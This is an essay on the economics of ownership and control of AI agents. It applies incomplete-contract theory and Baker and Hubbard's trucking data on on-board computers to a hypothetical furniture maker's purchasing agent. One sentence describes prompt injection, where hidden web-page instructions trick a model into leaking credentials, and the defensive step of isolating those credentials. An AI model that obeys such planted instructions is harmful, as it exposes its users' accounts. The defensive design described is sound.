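# How cheaper monitoring of AI agents changes who should own and control them

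## What it means to own and control an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited step-by-step direction. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text and computer commands. Ordinary software passes those commands to a browser, a file system or a shop's ordering page and returns the results to the model. Companies sell agents for research, customer support and routine office work. Since an agent can spend money and send messages in someone's name, it matters who can watch it, change it and stop it. Economists have long studied the same problem for trucks, machines and whole companies, mostly as a question of ownership.

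A furniture maker with twenty employees might want an agent to do its purchasing. The agent would keep track of screws, varnish and packaging, ask suppliers for quotes, compare them and place the orders. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list business procurement among the markets where agents are likely to catch on early, because comparing options takes people so much effort.

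The firm could rent an agent that a provider, the company supplying the model or the agent, runs for it. This is called a provider-operated deployment. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplies the agent software and a cloud machine for it to work on, and keeps the history of each task on its own servers. Or the firm could download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that users can also modify such models as they like. If the firm runs the model and the agent software on a machine it controls, it has a user-owned agent, which no provider can change or stop.

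### What there is to control

Many arrangements fall between those two cases, because different parties can hold different parts of an agent. The model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. The machine is the computer that runs the model or the one where the agent's commands take effect, which may be separate computers. The agent software, which engineers often call a harness, is the loop that calls the model and carries out its commands. The other parts are the accounts and passwords the agent uses, the logs of what it did, and the off switch.

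Engineers do separate these layers in practice. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first put the log, the harness and the working environment in one container, then separated them so that each could fail or change without taking the others down. Anthropic was particularly worried about credentials, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that trick a model into revealing whatever it can reach. It therefore moved the credentials for outside services to places that code written by the model cannot read.

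For the furniture maker, the layers fall out roughly like this:

| Layer | Provider-operated deployment | User-owned agent | User-run software calling a provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider | Firm, as its own copy | Provider |
| Machine | Provider | Firm | Provider's for the model, firm's for the agent software |
| Agent software | Provider; firm chooses instructions and tools | Firm | Firm |
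| Accounts and passwords | Firm holds the accounts; provider stores access keys | Firm | Firm |
| Logs | Provider stores them; firm can read and delete them | Firm | Firm keeps the full record; provider receives the text sent to the model |
| Off switch | Both: firm can interrupt a task, provider can end the service | Firm alone | Both: firm can stop the software, provider can refuse calls to the model |

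The last column shows the common mixture. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found that most depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Developers of seven of the 30 publish their agent framework for others to run, and the other 23 products are fully closed. So a firm that has its own agent software often still rents the model. Shahidi and colleagues use "ownership" more loosely than the table does. They contrast a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user carries from site to site, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform hosting the transaction lends out. Their example of a bring-your-own agent runs on an Anthropic model, so it would most likely belong in the last column.

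Some real products also don't fit neatly into the first column. Anthropic, for example, lets customers keep the working environment on their own infrastructure while it runs the rest. Off switches also vary. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products, but none for four that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once.

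Accounts also involve the company that provides them, which is not in the table. Suppose the furniture maker owns all six layers, but its main varnish supplier bars automated orders from its web shop. The supplier is deciding whether account holders must use their accounts by hand or may let software use them on their behalf. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats the right to make that decision as a separate object of control. The supplier can hold that right no matter who owns the agent.

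### Ownership as two rights

Because contracts leave things out, economists define the owner of a thing as whoever has the right to decide about whatever the contract omits, rather than whoever paid for it, as in everyday speech. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the published version of Hart's Nobel lecture, calls this right the residual control right. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the publisher and the printer never agreed on a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

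A second right usually comes with the first. LibreTexts' *Who Owns a Firm*, a textbook chapter, defines a firm's owner as someone with the right to control it and the residual claim, which is the right to what the firm earns after all contracted payments. In this report, ownership means both rights together. If the furniture maker buys a delivery van, it gets both, since it decides where the van goes and keeps the money from reselling it.

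The two rights can be separated even without software. Grossman and Hart define ownership by control alone and treat pay as a separate matter. For example, eighteenth-century shoemakers could earn piece rates whether they sewed at home or worked at a factory owner's machines. Fama and Jensen (1983) examined financial mutuals, nonprofits and other organizations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk.

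Software makes the separation easy for at least two reasons. One is that the seller can keep changing the product after the sale. Under a provider-operated deployment with a flat monthly fee, the furniture maker keeps whatever the agent saves and bears the loss from every bad order. That makes it the residual claimant on the purchasing work, like the manager in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) who pays a fixed fee and keeps whatever the business then yields. Yet the provider still decides when to replace the model or rewrite the harness. Anthropic's engineers, for example, found that one Claude model tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so they added resets to the harness. A later model did not have this tendency, and the resets became useless. Such decisions by the provider can change how much the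 furniture maker gains or loses from the agent's purchasing.

The other reason is that a model can be copied. Whoever has a van keeps others from using it, but thousands of firms can hold the same open-weight model, each with full practical control over its own copy (subject to the license). No copy has any resale value, because the next buyer can download the file for free. Control over its copy may therefore be worth a lot to the furniture maker, while the residual claim on the weights is worth about zero. The working system, which combines the model with the firm's supplier lists, approval rules and record of past orders, does have leftover value.

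### Contracts, monitoring and the cost of delegation

An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves some future situations unsettled because the parties could not foresee them, describe them or prove that they had happened. The furniture maker and its provider might agree on a price, a level of service and a ceiling for each order, but probably not on what happens if a new version of the model starts to favor large suppliers over the local sawmill. The instructions to the agent are also incomplete. For example, "Buy good varnish cheaply" leaves open how much quality to give up for a lower price. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goals to the incompleteness of contracts between people. Still, the firm and the provider are the parties who sign contracts and respond to money, and the agent is software they use.

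Something is contractible if both sides can observe it and prove it well enough for payment or penalties to depend on it. The Academy's paper makes clear that a party may see what happened and still be unable to describe it in advance or convince a judge of it afterwards. For example, a contract can depend on whether the agent exceeded its ceiling of €2,000 an order, but probably not on whether it made a decent effort to find a cheaper supplier, even if the firm's bookkeeper is quite sure that it didn't.

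Monitoring means observing what an agent or its user does, during the work or afterwards, well enough to act on it. The furniture maker may read the log to see why the agent chose one quote over another, and the provider may check whether the furniture maker is having the agent send bogus inquiries to a rival's suppliers. Verification is narrower. It means checking whether finished work is correct and does what was wanted. The furniture maker can verify an order by counting the boxes on the pallet and comparing the invoice with the quote, which can take little effort even when nobody could follow the thousands of steps that led to the order.

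Monitoring does not in itself require ownership. Grossman and Hart assume that any audit an employer could make of a subsidiary would also be possible if the subsidiary were a separate company. But they add in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be one of the residual rights, in which case what a party can find out depends on what it owns. This matters a great deal for agents, because a provider that stores the logs on its own servers already has them, but would need the user's cooperation to see the logs of a user-owned agent.

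Agency cost is the loss that arises when someone acts on another's behalf without bearing the full consequences, plus the cost of limiting that loss. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) divide it into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains. The agent they have in mind is a person, such as a manager. They also count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring. In this report, monitoring means only observation, and a spending limit counts as control.

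Suppose, for illustration, that the furniture maker spends €300 a month of staff time on spot checks, the provider spends €100 on a refund guarantee, and poor orders still cost €600. The agency cost is the total, €1,000. A new tool then replaces the spot checks and checks every order for €200 a month in total, which reduces the loss from poor orders to €250. With the guarantee unchanged, the agency cost falls to €550.

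### Three meanings of "should own"

That €450 saving does not yet favor ownership by either party. If the tool works just as well on the furniture maker's own machine, both arrangements gain €450 and their ranking does not change. Cheaper monitoring favors provider operation only if it adds more value to that arrangement than to user ownership. Trucking gives a reason to suspect that it might. On-board computers made drivers easier to monitor, and in VoxEU's account of the theory, the trucking firm should then own the truck. For AI agents, the question is therefore which arrangement yields more total value when monitoring gets cheaper, and for whom.

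"Should own" has several meanings. In terms of efficiency, the better arrangement creates more total value for the user, the provider and everyone else it affects, however they divide it. Suppose a provider operates an agent for a furniture maker, creating €1,000 of value a month, and keeps €700 of it. If the furniture maker owned the agent, the agent would create €800 a month, all of which would go to the furniture maker. Provider operation is more efficient, but at those prices the furniture maker would be €500 a month better off owning the agent.

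The market may or may not choose the efficient arrangement. In the example, the provider could bring it about by cutting its price by a little over €500, and would still come out ahead after winning the customer. But the furniture maker may refuse because it expects the price to rise again once its staff and records depend on the service, and it may find no contract that rules out every way of raising it. Hart's lecture adds the case of a party that would gain from control but lacks the money to buy it. Shahidi and colleagues warn that each firm can act sensibly in adopting agents while the result for all of them together is poor, as when cheap automated job applications overwhelm employers.

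Ownership and control also raise questions of fairness and safety. An arrangement can increase total value while giving nearly all the gain to one side, and people may reasonably object to that. It can also put outsiders at risk. Zhang and Xu argue that when users have an unconditional right to let agents operate their accounts, platforms and third parties bear part of the resulting risk, and the agent's supplier has too little reason to reduce it. Someone also has to be accountable for the damage. Hadfield and Koh discuss the option of registering every agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for whatever it does, but they note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. A furniture maker would be in that position if it were accountable for an agent that the agent's provider could alter overnight.

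## Why ownership matters when contracts are incomplete

Ownership affects how carefully people use a thing and how much they invest in improving it. Both effects depend on what other people can observe and prove, so cheaper monitoring can change who should own what. But it does so only under certain conditions, which economists worked out gradually from the 1970s on.

### Watching people and watching tools

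In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) consider two men lifting cargo into trucks. No one can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man contributed, so either can slack off and bear only part of the resulting loss. Someone could watch how quickly each man returns for the next crate, how many cigarette breaks he takes and whether the load tilts toward his side. But watching costs money, and the watcher may slack off too. Alchian and Demsetz propose giving the watcher the residual claim, which is whatever the team earns after its other members are paid, so that the watcher loses money by slacking off. If the watcher can also change who is on the team and sell the position, they call that person the owner of the firm.

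Alchian and Demsetz then applied the same reasoning to tools. Somebody who rents a hammer and doesn't pay for the extra wear has little reason to be careful with it. The owner can charge for damage that shows when the hammer comes back. But if the damage can be detected only while the hammer is being used, an absent owner has to set a rent that assumes careless use, so it is cheaper for people to own the hammers they use. They thought this was why employees were more likely to own trucks than other equally expensive equipment, since a driver can easily see how the truck is treated.

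So if an absent owner can see the wear cheaply, the user has one less reason to own. But this doesn't explain why the absent owner should own instead. Alchian and Demsetz pointed out that a buyer of wheat who worries about quality can put an inspector on the farm without buying the farm. They also thought that employers had no special authority. In their view, telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell you, because if either refuses, all you can do is stop dealing with them or sue.

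### What an owner can do that a customer cannot

Hart and Moore (1990) point out in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that an employer who owns the workplace can dismiss one worker and keep the building, the machines and the other workers, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Similarly, if the furniture maker from the earlier example owns the agent software, the accounts and the records, it can drop the model supplier and keep the rest. If it rents everything from one provider, it loses all of them when it leaves.

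Hart and Moore treat ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. People whose skills or preparations are useful only with that asset need the owner's consent to benefit from those skills or preparations. The owner can use this control to demand better terms after the other party has made an investment it cannot recover, which is called hold-up.

Grossman and Hart give the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant installs a boiler that works badly with impure coal. Coal can be impure in so many ways that their supply contract can't cover them all, and later the coal turns out to have too much ash. If the plant owns the mine, it can tell the miners to dig where there is less ash. If the mine owns the plant, it can have the plant modify the boiler. If they are separate companies, each can refuse to make its change, so they have to bargain.

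Earlier economists tended to see a merger as the cure for such disputes. Grossman and Hart objected that a mine owner who becomes the power plant's employee is just as self-interested as before. A merger shifts power from one side to the other, and the new owner can't credibly promise to use that power only when it helps both sides, because it is the power to make decisions that nobody could list in advance.

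In Grossman and Hart's model, each party first makes investments that nobody can prove in court, such as the effort of setting up a business well. Later it becomes clear which decisions the contract left open, and the parties bargain over them. Bargaining costs nothing in the model, so they always reach the best decision available at that point, whoever owns the assets. But ownership determines what each side would have if the talks failed. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties split the gain from agreeing equally, so for each investor:

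return on investment = ½ × (what it adds if talks fail) + ½ × (what it adds if they agree)

The talks never fail in the model. Even so, the possibility of failure counts for half of the investor's return.

### Who would still invest?

Suppose the furniture maker can spend €10,000 on tailoring its purchasing agent. Its staff would write down which sawmill tends to deliver wet timber in November, test the agent on old orders and correct its mistakes. This would add €16,000 of value, for a net gain of €6,000. No court could tell good tailoring from bad, so a contract can't reimburse the firm for doing it well.

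If the firm owns the agent, it keeps the improved version whether or not it reaches a deal. Its return is ½ × 16 + ½ × 16 = 16, so it spends the 10. If the provider owns the agent, the tailored setup stays on the provider's machines, so it is worth nothing to the firm if the relationship ends. The firm's return is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 16 = 8, because the provider can wait until the firm has spent its 10 and then raise the price by 8. A firm that expects this doesn't spend the 10, and the net value of 6 is never created.

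Nobody would notice this loss, because there is no price increase and no dispute. The provider is worse off too, since it would have earned 8 from the tailoring, but it cannot credibly promise not to raise the price.

The firm's return without ownership rises if it can take part of its work with it when it leaves. If its notes and test cases would be worth 5 with another provider, that return is ½ × 5 + ½ × 16 = 10.5, and it invests after all. The break-even point is 4, or a quarter of the value. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), which uses the same theory to study central coordination by AI, describes a café manager who is learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. If the manager owns the café and its ovens, that knowledge would bring in money even after a break with the franchise company. If the company owns them, the manager would lose that income and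 so has less reason to learn.

The provider can face the same problem. Suppose it can spend 10 on adapting the agent to this furniture maker's odd stock codes and delivery schedule, which would again add 16. If the provider owns the agent, it gets the full 16 and does the work. If the furniture maker owns the agent, the adaptation is worth nothing unless the furniture maker agrees to install it. The provider can then expect only 8, so it doesn't do the work, and the net gain of 6 is again lost. The problem arises only when the work is for one customer, because a provider that improves its model for thousands of customers doesn't depend on the consent of any one of them.

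If both investments are possible, each kind of ownership saves one and loses the other, so the two are equally good. If the adaptation added 24 instead of 16, the provider's half would be 12, and it would do the work even without owning the agent. The furniture maker should then be the owner, even though the provider's investment is more valuable, because only the furniture maker's investment depends on ownership.

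In Grossman and Hart's model, people choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest, and the results are less stark. One party should own everything if its investment is much more important than the other's, but separate ownership is better if both investments matter. An owner may invest too much, because the investment can bring the owner a higher return if talks fail than if they succeed.

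Sometimes the right owner is a person who invests nothing. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree and gets a third of the 240. That is only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, which is more than the 100 spent on learning. The chef has to bargain with the tycoon in either case, so making the tycoon the owner removes the skipper from the bargaining.

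A consultant who tailors agents for the furniture maker is in much the same position as the chef. If several companies could host the agent equally well, the consultant has more reason to do good work if the furniture maker owns it. But the host may be the only company with a good enough model. Hart and Moore show that ownership makes no difference when everyone involved is indispensable. Even if the furniture maker owned all the agent software, it would then still have to share the gains from tailoring with the model's supplier. So a firm that wants to protect its investment may benefit more from having a second supplier than from owning the software.

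Grossman and Hart checked their theory against the insurance business, where either the insurance company or the sales agent may own the list of clients. If the company owns the list, it can raise prices and drive clients away, which costs the agent the commissions on their renewals. An agent who owns the list can move those clients to another insurer. Agents should therefore own the list where renewals depend heavily on their service. In the figures they collected, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which clients often have to renew, but only about 12 percent for life insurance, where policies tend to run for many years.

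The pattern fits, but the kinds of insurance being compared differ in many other ways. Howard Marvel had offered another explanation in 1982, that companies tie agents to themselves to protect their spending on advertising. Grossman and Hart replied that this did not explain the difference between life and property insurance. For an AI agent, the closest thing to a client list is probably the record of past orders and corrections.

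### When cheaper monitoring changes the owner

The discussion so far has left out careless use of the agent. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard combined carelessness and bargaining in a theory of who should own a truck. Drivers who don't own their trucks may drive too fast to take a longer break, and the company pays for the wear. Drivers who own their trucks take better care of them, but they can refuse the return load that the company's dispatcher has found. Baker and Hubbard expected that dispatchers might then not try as hard to line up urgent loads, drivers might spend time looking for other work just to strengthen their bargaining position, and both might waste time haggling. In Grossman and Hart's main model, by contrast, bargaining wastes nothing, and only the investments made before it are inefficient.

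The furniture maker might carelessly have a rented agent request hundreds of quotes that nobody needs. Annoyed suppliers would then block the provider's agent, including for other customers. Suppose this costs 12. If the furniture maker owned the agent, suppliers would block only that agent, so the furniture maker would use it carefully.

But user ownership also has costs. Suppose the provider still supplies updates and connections to suppliers. Whenever the provider wants to change how the agent logs in, or move large jobs to nighttime, it needs the furniture maker's consent, and the furniture maker can hold out for a discount. If the resulting bargaining costs are 8, the user should own the agent, because 8 is less than 12.

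Now suppose a new tool lets the provider monitor how customers use the agent. It costs c and cuts the loss from carelessness to 2.

| Arrangement | Carelessness | Bargaining | Monitoring | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User owns | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Provider owns, no monitoring | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Provider owns, with monitoring | 2 | 0 | c | 2 + c |

Provider ownership costs 2 + c, where c is the cost of the tool, and user ownership costs 8, so provider ownership is better if c is below 6. If the tool costs 3, for example, provider ownership costs 5 and saves 3.

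A provider that already owns the agent would buy the tool at any price below 10, because the tool prevents 10 worth of carelessness. But if the price is between 6 and 10, user ownership would still be cheaper overall. So a provider's decision to monitor its agents is not in itself evidence that it should own them.

### What has to be true for this to work

The tool has to make the user's conduct contractible. A provider that sees 300 requests for quotes in a log must also be able to show that most of them were pointless, and to charge for them or limit them under the contract. Even without that ability, seeing the requests may help a little, because the provider can threaten to end the service. Some work is hard to judge even when watched closely. Alchian and Demsetz contrasted dock workers, whose effort is visible, with lawyers. Watching a lawyer reveals little about what the lawyer is thinking,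 and anyone who wanted to direct the work in detail would have to prepare much of the case themselves.

The tool must also leave the bargaining costs of user ownership unchanged. Baker and Hubbard explicitly assume this for trucks. On-board computers show how a company's drivers treat its trucks, but don't stop an owner-operator from turning down a load. The assumption is less likely to hold for agents. If using the same logs to settle disputes under user ownership cut the bargaining costs from 8 to 1, the user should own the agent no matter how cheap monitoring became.

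Grossman and Hart show that if the parties could write either their investments or the later decisions into the contract, any ownership arrangement would give the best possible result. Extremely good monitoring of everything would therefore make ownership unimportant, rather than keep strengthening the case for the provider.

Monitoring also can't replace investments whose quality nobody can prove. A log may show that the furniture maker's staff spent three days tailoring the agent, but not whether they did it well. If the furniture maker stops tailoring when the provider owns the agent, the 6 from the investment example also counts as a cost of provider ownership. The total is then 2 + c + 6, or 8 + c, compared with 8 for user ownership, so even free monitoring only produces a tie. In the trucking model, the driver's main contribution is driving well, which a computer can record. Users who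 spend weeks teaching an agent about their business make a contribution that is much harder to record.

The example also assumes that whoever controls the agent bears the gains and losses in its value. Baker and Hubbard explain that a trucking company would willingly send a truck on trips that ruin the engine if it decided where the truck went but the driver bore the loss in resale value. They argue that this is why owner-operators keep the right to refuse loads. An AI provider on a flat fee may be in a similar position, and monitoring the user wouldn't change that, because the provider chooses the model while the furniture maker pays for the bad orders.

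### When only some of the work is visible

Monitoring may also do harm if it covers only part of a job, according to the multitask argument that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed in papers of 1991 and 1994. *Make versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard 2003) applies this argument to drivers who also unload and sort the cargo. The company knows the distance and the arrival times, but not how a driver divided the day between driving and handling cargo. A driver can take longer over the boxes and make up the time by speeding between stops. If the company puts a lot of weight on punctuality, it may make the speeding worse.

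Something similar could happen in the furniture maker's office. Its bookkeeper has ten hours a week to look after the agent, and can spend them checking orders or teaching the agent about suppliers. Suppose the first five hours of each task are worth €40 an hour to the firm, and any further hours are worth €10. A bookkeeper on a fixed salary who divides the time evenly produces €400 of value a week. The firm then installs a tool that counts checks, and starts paying the bookkeeper a bonus for each one. The bookkeeper now spends all ten hours checking, which produces €200 plus €50, or €250. The firm gets twice as many checks but is €150 a week worse off, before paying the bonus.

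This happens because both tasks compete for the same hours and only one earns a reward. The firm can try to measure the teaching too. If it can't, it may do better with a smaller bonus or none. Baker and Hubbard describe trucking companies doing the equivalent by putting less emphasis on punctuality or allowing more slack in the schedule.

The same effect can change the result of the monitoring example. Suppose the provider's tool cuts the cost of visible carelessness from 12 to 2, but customers concentrate on avoiding trouble and write worse instructions, which costs 5. Provider ownership then costs 7 + c, so it beats user ownership only if monitoring costs less than 1.

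Ownership can also distort effort in this way. It gives people a strong reason to look after whatever raises the value of their own asset and little reason to do anything else. Companies rarely use owner-operators for deliveries that involve much service, for instance. According to Baker and Hubbard's 2003 paper, Holmström and Milgrom concluded that who owns the assets should depend partly on how a firm combines tasks into jobs. Likewise, a user who owns an agent will look after what it does for them, but may care much less whether it pesters suppliers who can't complain.

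### Why companies own things

Another gap in the theory concerns ownership by firms. In Hart and Moore's model, the owners are individuals who decide for themselves how much to invest. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmström (1999) objected that, taken literally, this explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Most of the machines in a factory belong to a company, not to the people who work with them every day.

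Holmström's explanation builds on the multitask argument. As Baker and Hubbard summarize it, a firm owns the assets because this weakens the strong incentives that individual owners would have. The firm can then balance the rewards for different tasks and give people more complicated jobs. In a later essay, *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets*, Holmström added that a firm holding all the assets has the most power to decide how to organize the work. Workers who dislike the result can still leave and take their skills with them.

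In the same essay, Holmström argued that Grossman and Hart had explained markets better than firms. Independent owners can refuse to trade and go elsewhere, which gives them a reason to build something valuable. The threat of hold-up therefore makes investing worthwhile for the owner, even though it discourages the other party from investing.

Oliver Hart came to share some of these doubts. In *A Theory of Firm Scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) wrote that the original model had no room for hierarchy or delegation. They also wrote in the abstract that the approach is generally agreed to suit firms run by their owners better than large companies. Gans (2025), in *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium*, built a market model on the same property-rights theory. In this model, managers whose skills matter to a firm's long-term performance start the firm but don't remain its owners, because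 they sell it to outside investors.

The investment example treated the furniture maker as one person. If a workshop's owner sets up the agent personally, the 16 goes to the person who did the work. In a firm with twenty employees, the bookkeeper may do the tailoring while the firm owns the agent and keeps the 16. The firm then has to motivate the bookkeeper with pay, promotion or trust, just as the provider has to motivate its engineers. User ownership still protects the firm from a price increase by the provider, but if only the bookkeeper understands the setup, the bookkeeper may demand a raise.

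## What happened when trucks could be monitored

Before on-board computers came on the market in the late 1980s, an American trucking company knew whether a truck had arrived on time but had little idea how the driver had treated it on the way. By 1992, 19 percent of tractor-trailers had on-board computers, and by 1997, 34 percent did. Economists had a theory about what should follow, but Baker and Hubbard remarked in a draft from 2000 that hardly anyone had tested it directly. They did so with government surveys of tens of thousands of trucks. One of their studies looks at whether drivers or companies own the trucks, and the other at whether firms with goods to ship run their own trucks or hire someone else's.

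### What the computers could do

The simpler device, a trip recorder, cost about $500 in 1992. It recorded when the engine was running, how fast the truck went, how hard the driver braked and how much fuel the truck burned. At the end of the trip, the driver handed a floppy disk or data cartridge to the dispatcher, who assigns trucks and drivers to loads. The company could then tell whether the driver had sped or taken long breaks, and its mechanics could look up engine faults, but it was too late to change anything about the trip.

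A more advanced device cost $3,000 to $4,000, or about $150 a month to lease. It recorded everything a trip recorder did, reported the truck's location during the trip, and carried short text messages between driver and dispatcher. *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard 2003) reports that before these devices, drivers more than about 25 miles away were out of radio range. They pulled over every three or four hours to find a phone, and the dispatcher couldn't reach them in between.

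On-board computers therefore had two effects that are easy to confuse. They helped with monitoring by letting companies see how drivers behaved and reward or punish them for it. They helped with coordination by letting dispatchers put trucks to better use, for example by finding a load near where a truck was about to come free. Trip recorders helped with monitoring but hardly at all with coordination, while the advanced device helped with both.

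Hubbard measured the coordination effect separately. In 1997, trucks with the advanced device covered 13 percent more loaded miles while in use than trucks without a computer, and there was little sign that better driver behavior contributed. About three quarters of the gain came from long trips with general-purpose trailers. Hubbard (2000), in *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies*, found that monitoring, by contrast, was worth most where drivers were tempted to misbehave, where their effort was important, and where insurers wanted proof of what drivers had done.

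### Careful driving and the load home

Suppose a truck takes machine parts from Chicago to Dallas. The dispatcher often doesn't choose the return load until the truck has nearly arrived, because shippers' needs change by the hour and deciding late keeps trucks fuller. The driver may not like the load, perhaps because it goes to a congested city or involves a long wait. A company driver who quits over it has to find another way home, but an owner-operator owns the truck and can drive off in it, so the dispatcher has to bargain.

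Truckers call this right "no forced dispatch". Owner-operators had it in practice even when they had signed over control. Federal rules required many of them to sign leases that gave a company control of their trucks, but companies let them leave with the trucks even if they broke the lease. Baker and Hubbard call the clauses giving companies control "a legal fiction". They also cite David Maister's 1980 book on owner-operator fleets, which lists refused loads as by far the most common complaint about owner-operators.

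Baker and Hubbard set this bargaining against the careless driving of company drivers, which computers should reduce, and made five predictions:

- Among trips outside the local area, drivers own more of the trucks on longer trips, because a long trip offers more chances to speed and then rest.
- Drivers own more of the trucks whose trailers usually come home empty, such as logging trailers, because there is less to bargain over.
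- Driver ownership falls where trucks get on-board computers.
- It falls most on long trips.
- The computers improve the driving of company drivers more than that of owner-operators, who already bear the cost of fuel and wear.

### Fewer drivers owned their trucks

In a survey every five years, the Census Bureau asked the owners of a random sample of trucks how far from home each truck usually worked, what it carried, what trailer it pulled, whether it had an on-board computer and whether an owner-operator drove it. Baker and Hubbard used the answers about diesel tractors, the front halves of tractor-trailers. Their data covered 19,308 tractors in 1987, when almost none had a computer, and 35,204 in 1992.

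| Usual distance from base | Owner-operator share, 1987 | Owner-operator share, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | 14.6% | 10.1% |
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |

The overall share of trucks owned by their drivers fell by about 30 percent in five years. At both the start and the end of that period, drivers owned a larger share of the trucks used for long trips than of those used for short ones, as Baker and Hubbard had predicted.

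The prediction about trailers also held. In 1987, owner-operators drove 18.1 percent of trucks with dump, grain, livestock and logging trailers, which usually come home empty, and 14.0 percent of other trucks. The gap appeared at every distance. Baker and Hubbard point out that this would be odd if companies owned trucks mainly to spare drivers the financial risk, unless that risk happened to be smaller for trailers that come home empty.

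But the trailer result deserves less weight than the others, because Baker and Hubbard changed their prediction after seeing the data. In the 2000 draft, they expected more owner-operators on general-purpose trailers. They argued that loads for these trailers are so easy to find that a driver gains little bargaining power by looking for alternatives. The difference they found was tiny, 14.4 percent against 13.8 percent. For the published paper, they grouped the trailers differently and based the prediction on return loads.

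Computers were also much more common on company trucks. On trips of 500 miles or more, 35 percent of company drivers had one in 1992, compared with 10 percent of owner-operators. After adjusting for distance and local market conditions, Baker and Hubbard estimated a 96 percent chance that a truck with a computer had a company driver, compared with 85 percent for a truck without one. A company that already owns its trucks has more reason to buy monitoring equipment, so these figures don't show that the computers changed who owned the trucks. To test that, Baker and Hubbard needed to look at changes over time.

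### Following the same kind of work

The surveys didn't follow individual trucks, so Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks into narrow market segments by state, cargo, trailer and distance, such as California trucks carrying food over long distances in refrigerated vans. They then checked whether owner-operators' share fell most in the segments where computers spread the most. Comparing each segment with itself over time removes the effect of any constant difference between segments, such as if drivers in one part of the country always bargain harder.

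There were 3,676 segments with at least one truck in both years. The main estimates use only the 426 segments that had both company drivers and owner-operators in both years. These were larger than average and held over 30 percent of the trucks. The estimated relationship was:

ln(C/O in 1992) − ln(C/O in 1987) = 0.532 × A + other factors

Here C is the share of company drivers, O is the share of owner-operators, A is the share of trucks with a computer in 1992, and ln is the natural logarithm. If computer adoption goes from 0 to 20 percent in a segment with 88 company drivers for every 12 owner-operators, the right side rises by 0.2 × 0.532, or about 0.11. The ratio of company drivers to owner-operators then rises by about 11 percent, and the owner-operators' share of drivers falls from 12 percent to about 10.9 percent.

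Baker and Hubbard calculated that, across the industry, an increase in computer adoption from 0 to 20 percent was associated with an 8 percent fall in the owner-operator share. The share fell by about 30 percent and adoption reached about 20 percent, so the computers would account for slightly over a quarter of the decline. On long trips, the same increase in adoption was associated with a 15 percent fall. The industry-wide estimate is rough, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to an effect twice as large.

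To include the other segments, Baker and Hubbard blended each segment's figures with the average for its distance. For example, they counted a long-trip segment with ten trucks and no owner-operators in 1987 as having about 10.6 percent owner-operators, half the long-trip average. With this method, 20 percent adoption went with a fall in the owner-operator share of 13 percent overall and 17 percent on long trips. The margins of error are much smaller, but Baker and Hubbard warn that they are probably too small, because the blended figures are themselves estimates.

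Driver ownership fell more with computer adoption on trucks whose trailers can usually get a load home, where there was more to bargain over. For the other trailers, the estimates would imply that adoption went with more driver ownership. The theory doesn't explain that, so I would not read much into the size of the estimates.

### Other explanations for the decline

Companies chose which trucks to put computers in, so computers and company ownership could have spread together even if neither caused the other. For example, if return loads became easier to find in some segment, companies would have more reason to own the trucks, because there would be more to bargain over, and more reason to track their location. Baker and Hubbard reply that shipping patterns changed little between 1987 and 1992, so big shifts of this kind are unlikely.

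Baker and Hubbard also ran a test using instrumental variables, which relies on something that makes companies more likely to buy computers but has no other influence on changes in ownership. They chose the outbound cargo. Computers are more common on trucks that carry petroleum or chemicals, for example, partly because insurers want proof of how the driver behaved. But the trailer is empty when the driver and dispatcher argue over the load home, so its earlier cargo shouldn't matter.

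In this test, an increase in adoption from 0 to 20 percent lowered the owner-operator share by 2.3 percentage points, about half of the total decline. Baker and Hubbard therefore concluded that the computers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decline. The test would be unreliable if something else linked to cargo changed in those years. For instance, if chemical companies had become more afraid of lawsuits, they might have insisted on company drivers whether or not the trucks had computers.

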